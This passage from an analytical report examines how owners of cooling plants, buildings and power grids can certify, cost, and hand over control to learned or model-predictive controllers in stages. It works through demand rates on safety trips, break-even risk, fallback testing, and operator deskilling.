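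An inventory also does not show whether a utility can explain a particular decision. The complaint in Wilden's article that most utilities could not is one expert's opinion, but regulators could test it by picking a past command and asking a utility to reproduce it.

Most of the necessary records would take little storage. If a controller used ten networks with a million weights each, at four bytes a weight, saving a copy every day would take about 15 GB a year. If the sensor readings, software version and any random choices were saved too, engineers could rerun a decision exactly. They would then know what the controller read and did, but it would still be difficult to find out why the network produced one command rather than another. To investigate, they could change one reading at a time and see when the command changed.

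### Does the separation hold near a limit?

Designers avoid most of the certification problem by keeping the learned controller outside the safety function. Egawa and Mariani describe conventional backups and supervisors that restrict an AI's actions, and ASTM F3269 takes a similar approach for unmanned aircraft. But the safety function's required integrity level depends on how often it has to act, and the learned controller can change that.

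Suppose a trip shuts down the equipment in a server hall at 30°C. The trip develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and a yearly test always finds it. A fault goes undetected for half a year on average, so the trip has a 0.5% chance of being out of order when needed, which is SIL 2 if demands are rare.

Suppose also that the hall's daily peak temperature varies around a target in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1°C. An accident happens if a peak passes 30°C while the trip is faulty. With λ hidden faults a year, *D* demands a year and *T* years between tests, the number of accidents a year is

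$$\lambda\left[1-\frac{1-e^{-DT}}{DT}\right]$$

The part in brackets is the chance that a demand arrives after a fault develops and before the next test finds it.

| Target for the daily peak | Demands on the trip | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 26°C | One in 86 years | One in about 17,000 years |
| 27°C | One in 2 years | One in about 475 years |
| 28°C | Eight a year | One in about 115 years |

An assessor would not accept the first row as it stands, because IEC 61508 does not let an owner claim that an uncertified control system fails dangerously less often than about once in 11 years. With that failure rate, the 26°C target gives one accident in about 2,350 years. The 28°C target is still about 20 times as dangerous, even though the trip is unchanged.

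The trip's rating also drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Eight demands a year is too many to rate it by its chance of failing when needed, so the assessor has to use failures per hour. One fault in 100 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is in the SIL 1 range. The optimizer has used up safety margin that the original hazard analysis relied on.

If the learned controller halved the standard deviation to 0.5°C, a 28°C target would again be four standard deviations below the trip, and ordinary variation would cause only one demand in 86 years. To claim this benefit, an owner needs evidence about rare peaks as well as ordinary days, because temperatures during a fan failure or heat wave may not follow the same distribution. A fixed ceiling on the target, enforced outside the controller, would limit the demand rate without relying on the learned policy.

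The calculation also depends on the trip failing independently of the controller. If both use one thermometer that reads 3°C low, the controller could let the hall reach 31°C while the trip registers only 28°C. Separate software would not prevent this, so the trip needs its own sensor. The trip also has to act fast enough for the quickest temperature rise the optimizer can cause, which may be faster than under the old rules.

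On a power grid, protective relays that work perfectly can still help a failure spread, because each disconnection can put more strain on the rest of the grid. A learned dispatcher that kept more lines near their limits could make such cascading failures more likely without disabling any relays. The hazard analysis therefore has to cover how the relays' actions affect the rest of the grid.

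## Weighing the gain against the risk and handing over control in stages

A learned controller can meet every standard that applies to it and still be a bad investment. Its owner has to weigh the yearly gain against the upkeep and the added risk of a serious failure:

$$B = G - U - \Delta p\,L$$

Here *B* is the net benefit, *G* is the yearly gain, *U* is the yearly upkeep (including a share of the installation cost), Δ*p* is the added chance of a failure in a year, and *L* is the cost of that failure. The owner breaks even when Δ*p* equals (*G* − *U*)/*L*.

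### Two illustrative cases

Suppose a learned controller saves a cooling site $400,000 a year and costs $100,000 a year to maintain, and an outage would cost $10 million. The site breaks even if the controller adds 3 percentage points to the annual risk of an outage. About 100 site-years without an outage would rule out an annual risk above 3% at 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule. A company with 50 similar sites could accumulate that many site-years in two years.

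Suppose a learned controller on a power grid gains $5 million a year after upkeep but could cause a $5 billion blackout. It breaks even if the chance of that blackout is 0.1% a year. Establishing that the risk is no higher than this would take about 3,000 years of operation without such a blackout, or a century across thirty comparable grids.

These records put an upper bound on the total failure rate, but the formula uses only the increase over the old rules. If the old rules at the cooling site already cause an outage in 1% of years, the learned controller's outage rate could reach 4% before the owner lost money, and 75 site-years of records would be enough.

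Both cases also assume that every failure of the policy becomes a disaster. A fallback controller, or harm that staff can reverse, changes the result:

| Illustrative case | Break-even failure rate of the policy | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling site | 3% a year | 100 site-years |
| Cooling site, fallback prevents nine in ten outages | 30% a year | 10 site-years |
| Cooling site, each incident costs $100,000 | 3 incidents a year | 1 site-year |
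| Grid function | 0.1% a year | 3,000 years |
| Grid function, fallback prevents nine in ten blackouts | 1% a year | 300 years |

The $100,000 incident could happen in a hall that warms slowly enough for staff to restore the old rules before any servers shut down. Slow dynamics reduce the harm and give the fallback more time to work.

The owner still has to show that the fallback is that good. Twenty-nine successful takeovers in a row would support, at 95% confidence, the claim that it works at least nine times in ten. A cooling plant could stage them in a few weeks, though some should take place in hot weather. To bring the grid's 3,000 years down to 30, the fallback would have to prevent 99 out of 100 blackouts. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 300 successful tests in a row. No operator can endanger a live grid 300 times, so most of the evidence would have to come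 from simulation.

### Where expected value misleads

The formula treats a steady loss of $10 million a year the same as a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion. Suppose one company runs 100 of these cooling sites, each with an added outage risk of 1% a year. It gains $30 million a year after upkeep and expects to lose $10 million a year in outages. If the sites fail independently, it can pay for the outages as they come. If a shared software fault stops them all together once a century, the average loss is the same, but that one event costs as much as 33 years of gains. Because failures can be correlated, 100 sites running the same software through one mild summer also provide far less evidence about the risk than 100 independent site-years would.

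Relying on a best guess at an unknown probability can also give the wrong answer. Suppose engineers think the grid controller's added risk is probably 0.01% a year, but see a one-in-ten chance that they have misunderstood something and the risk is 2%. At 0.01%, the controller earns $4.5 million a year. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk is about 0.21% and the controller loses about $5.5 million a year. Almost all of that loss comes from the unlikely 2% case, and ruling that case out would take about 150 failure-free years.

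The gain and the loss may also fall on different people. If the utility keeps the $5 million but would bear only 2% of the cost of a blackout, it would lose $100 million in a blackout. It would then break even at an added risk of 5% a year, 50 times the break-even risk for the utility and its customers together. At an added risk of 1% a year, the utility gains $4 million a year on average, while it and its customers together lose $45 million. Regulators therefore need to use the full cost of a blackout in the calculation.

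Service contracts can create the same problem. If a vendor takes a third of the savings and pays nothing for outages, it profits whenever its software runs closer to a limit. Zanetti, Blum and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite problem in *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control*. Companies that monitor buildings have traditionally reported faults without operating the equipment. If they start to run MPC, they take on the operating risk, and the industry has no clear way to divide the liability, which makes vendors cautious and slows adoption.

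### What it costs to keep the old rule

Δ*p* and *U* are both differences from the existing rule, which also needs maintenance and can fail. When conditions change, the rule may become the riskier choice, making Δ*p* negative. Germany's 50.2 Hz setting was harmless until solar power grew, and replacing it cost at least tens of millions of euros.

Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024), in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, argue that good rules fall further behind advanced control as a building's goals multiply. An engineer can write a sound rule for a constant electricity price, but it is much harder to write one that handles hourly prices, wildfire smoke, a rooftop solar array and an emissions limit together. The argument is plausible but unproven, because when Khabbazi and colleagues tried to test whether complex electricity prices increase the savings from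 advanced control, they found too few reliable trials to tell.

Zanetti and colleagues' study of a Berkeley office building provides evidence both for and against replacing fixed rules with model predictive control (MPC). In spring 2025, one of the building's four rooftop cooling units had no working compressors and another had lost half its capacity. Parts of the building overheated under the ordinary rules. After the researchers entered the reduced capacity, MPC drew in cold outdoor air all night and kept the building more comfortable the next day, although some rooms became too cold. During an earlier wildfire, however, staff closed the outdoor air dampers, and MPC malfunctioned because it was still set up to use outdoor air. In both cases, someone had to update the software to reflect the change.

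Owners can also rewrite the rule. If the engineering costs $150,000 every five years, that averages $30,000 a year, compared with $100,000 a year for the learned controller's upkeep in the illustrative case. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends checking whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing a more complex one based on AI.

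### Upkeep in practice

The Berkeley project, which ran from 2020 to 2025 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, documented its labor in unusual detail. Model predictive control (MPC) ran the heating and cooling on two floors, about 65,000 square feet of mostly office space. The controller refitted part of its building model to recent data every day. Zanetti and colleagues report energy savings of about 40% in the first tests. For later tests, which used experimental electricity prices that changed every hour, they estimate savings of 45% on energy and 61% on cost.

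MPC was in charge for only 104 days in all, and the work took 354 person-days:

| Project | Days under MPC | Person-days of work |
|---|---|---|
| First version, to save energy | 31 | 239 |
| Version that responds to hourly prices | 46 | 88 |
| Version with a standard description of the building's data | 27 | 27 |

Much of this work had little to do with the control algorithm. Between the first two versions, the team switched weather services, connected to a new source of electricity-use data, adapted the software to occupancy schedules that the building's staff had introduced, and added a wildfire mode. The standard data description in the third version replaced hundreds of lines of code, but some queries took minutes or hours, far too slow for live control. A learned controller using the same data would have had these problems too.

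The figures mix upkeep with research, so they don't give the yearly cost of upkeep alone, but they show how easily labor can use up the savings. Suppose heating and cooling cost $1 per square foot a year and a person-day costs $800. A 61% saving would then be worth about $40,000 a year, and the 88 days spent on the second version would cost almost two years of savings. Coding agents could now do some of this work. Zanetti and colleagues propose using them but warn that a plausible but slightly wrong setpoint could damage equipment before anyone catches it.

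After the first tests, the building's staff improved the fixed rules by adding schedules and adjustable settings based on what MPC had done. Henze and colleagues report that simple rules of this kind captured much of MPC's energy saving with far less complexity. The later version of MPC still saved 45% against the improved rules, but it ran in all four seasons and could now switch units on and off outside working hours. This makes the result hard to compare with the original 40% saving, so it is unclear how much of that saving the rules captured.

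Other cost figures are scarce. Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed discuss costs or related difficulties. One team spent 190 engineer-days putting MPC into a house, and 40 of those days would recur in each new house. At $800 a day, those 40 days cost $32,000. If a household spends $2,000 a year on heating and cooling and saves 16%, the savings would take 100 years to cover that cost. Mulayim and colleagues' estimate of two days to set up a learning algorithm would shorten this to five years, but it leaves out other installation work. *Commercial building HVAC demand flexibility with model predictive control* (2025) suggests that standard products could work for houses and small commercial buildings, while very large sites may save enough to pay for custom designs. Many medium and large commercial buildings are too varied for standard products and save too little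 to pay for custom designs.

According to Henze and colleagues, Siemens stopped its MPC work for commercial buildings around 2016, and Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019. They also report that decision-makers commonly see savings from advanced control as fragile. An optimizer stops saving energy if its network connection fails, whereas insulation keeps working. An owner should therefore multiply the expected gain by the share of the year the controller is likely to run. At 70%, the cooling site's expected gain falls from $400,000 to $280,000, and its break-even risk falls from 3% to 1.8%.

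### Stages of a handover

Owners can limit what they stand to lose while the evidence is still thin. CISA recommends testing on purpose-built equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, such as real controllers connected to a simulated plant. The controller can then take over the live plant in stages, for example:

| Stage | What the controller does | Evidence for moving up | Trigger for moving back |
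|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Calculates commands that nobody uses | Commands arrive on time and within limits, even with faulty sensors | Repeated missing or forbidden commands |
| Advice | Recommends commands to operators | Measured effects match the forecasts | Operators reject more advice, or approve it unread |
| Limited authority | Controls a few units or a narrow range | No broken limits, and successful live tests of the fallback | A broken limit or a failed takeover |
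| Alternating trials | Takes turns with the old rules | Savings exceed upkeep by more than the measurement error | Savings fall below upkeep |
| Wider limits | Gains range one limit at a time | A clean record in hot, cold and busy periods | New equipment, a major update or unfamiliar conditions |

Shadow running can't show what the model's commands would have done, because the plant never carries them out. If the old rules hold a setpoint constant, shadow running would not reveal that the model ignores it. The owner therefore has to let the model make small changes before trusting it with large ones.

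Advice works best when operators have time to consider it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based advisory tools in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for preventing overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead, and the operators keep full control. An advisory stage is a poor fit for a cooling optimizer that produces new settings every five minutes, as Google's operators found before the company moved to direct control.

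CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice. But asking people to approve every command may add little protection. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that if a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors faster than people can, people cannot check those decisions in real time either. That is another reason to let software screen routine commands.

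Limiting a learned controller's authority caps the loss it can cause. Zhan and colleagues' policy, for example, took control of its server rooms a few cooling units at a time. Each step needs its own performance record, because a policy that has made only small changes in airflow is untested on large ones.

Trials that alternate between the new controller and the existing one measure the gain. The Berkeley team first alternated whole weeks of model predictive control (MPC) and ordinary control, because heat stored in the building affects the results less with weekly changeovers than with daily ones. It planned two-week MPC runs for its next trial, but only one of the four lasted that long. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend testing for at least a week and ideally a month or more. Henze and colleagues would rather have a neutral third party measure the savings than researchers with an interest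 in a striking result.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence for moving to the next stage. In summer 2025 the Berkeley team left MPC unattended for most of a test, and no occupants complained. But MPC used less energy than it otherwise would have, partly because its settings gave slightly less weight to comfort and nobody had retuned them for the new prices. The owner should record temperatures as well as complaints.

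Waiting also costs money. At the illustrative cooling site, a year of shadow running costs $100,000 in upkeep and saves nothing. A year of limited authority captures a quarter of the gain, which just covers the upkeep. If the policy adds no risk at full authority, another year at limited authority costs the owner $300,000 in lost savings. If full authority would add a 6% risk, the extra year leaves the owner $300,000 better off on average.

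CISA also recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control. The owner should write these thresholds down before the trial and name someone who can act on them without asking the vendor. How far to move back depends on the cause. A jump in a sensor's readings after recalibration might justify a week of narrow limits. If the controller breaks a limit and the takeover then fails, it should go back to shadow running.

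### Operators who seldom operate

After a successful handover, operators have little to do until something goes wrong, and by then they may be out of practice. The psychologist Bainbridge described this problem in process plants and aircraft more than 40 years ago. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions. After years of watching a computer do it, they may overshoot and make the process oscillate, then struggle to tell whether the plant or their own correction caused it.

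Monitoring an automatic controller is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as the X-15's adaptive system did.

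Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that people about to take manual control arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. A slowly warming building may allow that time, but a voltage collapse does not. Bainbridge concludes that the response to failures that develop within seconds must be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

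*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends this argument to AI agents and adds that new staff may never learn the skills needed to take over. Bainbridge had a similar worry about plants that relied on former manual operators, whose successors would lack that experience.

Medicine offers direct but conflicting evidence on whether skills decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centers introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the fall.

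Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after AI use and found no significant decline. Experienced doctors found at least one larger growth in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds of finding one were 0.93 times as high as before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A decline as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. Neither study provides much evidence about control rooms. Skills could fade faster there because a plant operator may go months without changing a setpoint, while a doctor using AI still performs the whole procedure.

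A better controller may reduce the incentive to keep staff in practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization whose staff check work with the help of an automated tool. In their example, a better tool raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3%, so the organization stops paying for routine practice. When the better tool first fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% when the weaker tool fails. The gap then narrows as staff retrain. These figures come from the model rather than from measurements.

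In the model, skill also depends on who bears the loss. In one version, an organization that bears less than about 6% of the harm from errors pays for no practice. The utility in the illustrative grid case bears 2% of a blackout's cost, so it would fall below that threshold.

Regulators can require practice instead of relying on the owner's incentives. Gan and Gan describe US rules under which a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active, and an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. They also cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did.

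Bainbridge suggests giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift, or simulator practice if that is impractical. Running the old rules on alternate days exercises the fallback but doesn't give operators this practice, because they are still watching a computer control the system. Operators need to practice diagnosis as well as control. Gan and Gan report that pilots who rely on automation keep their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

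The cost of training therefore belongs in the upkeep term. If ten operators at the cooling site each practice for five days a year at $800 a day, upkeep rises by $40,000 and the break-even risk falls from 3% to 2.6%. Suppose the site needs a manual takeover in 1% of years, and practice raises the chance of success from 25% to 75%. Training then prevents an average of $50,000 in losses a year, $10,000 more than it costs. If takeovers were needed in only 0.1% of years, it would prevent an average of $5,000 a year, and an owner who considered only expected cost would cancel it.
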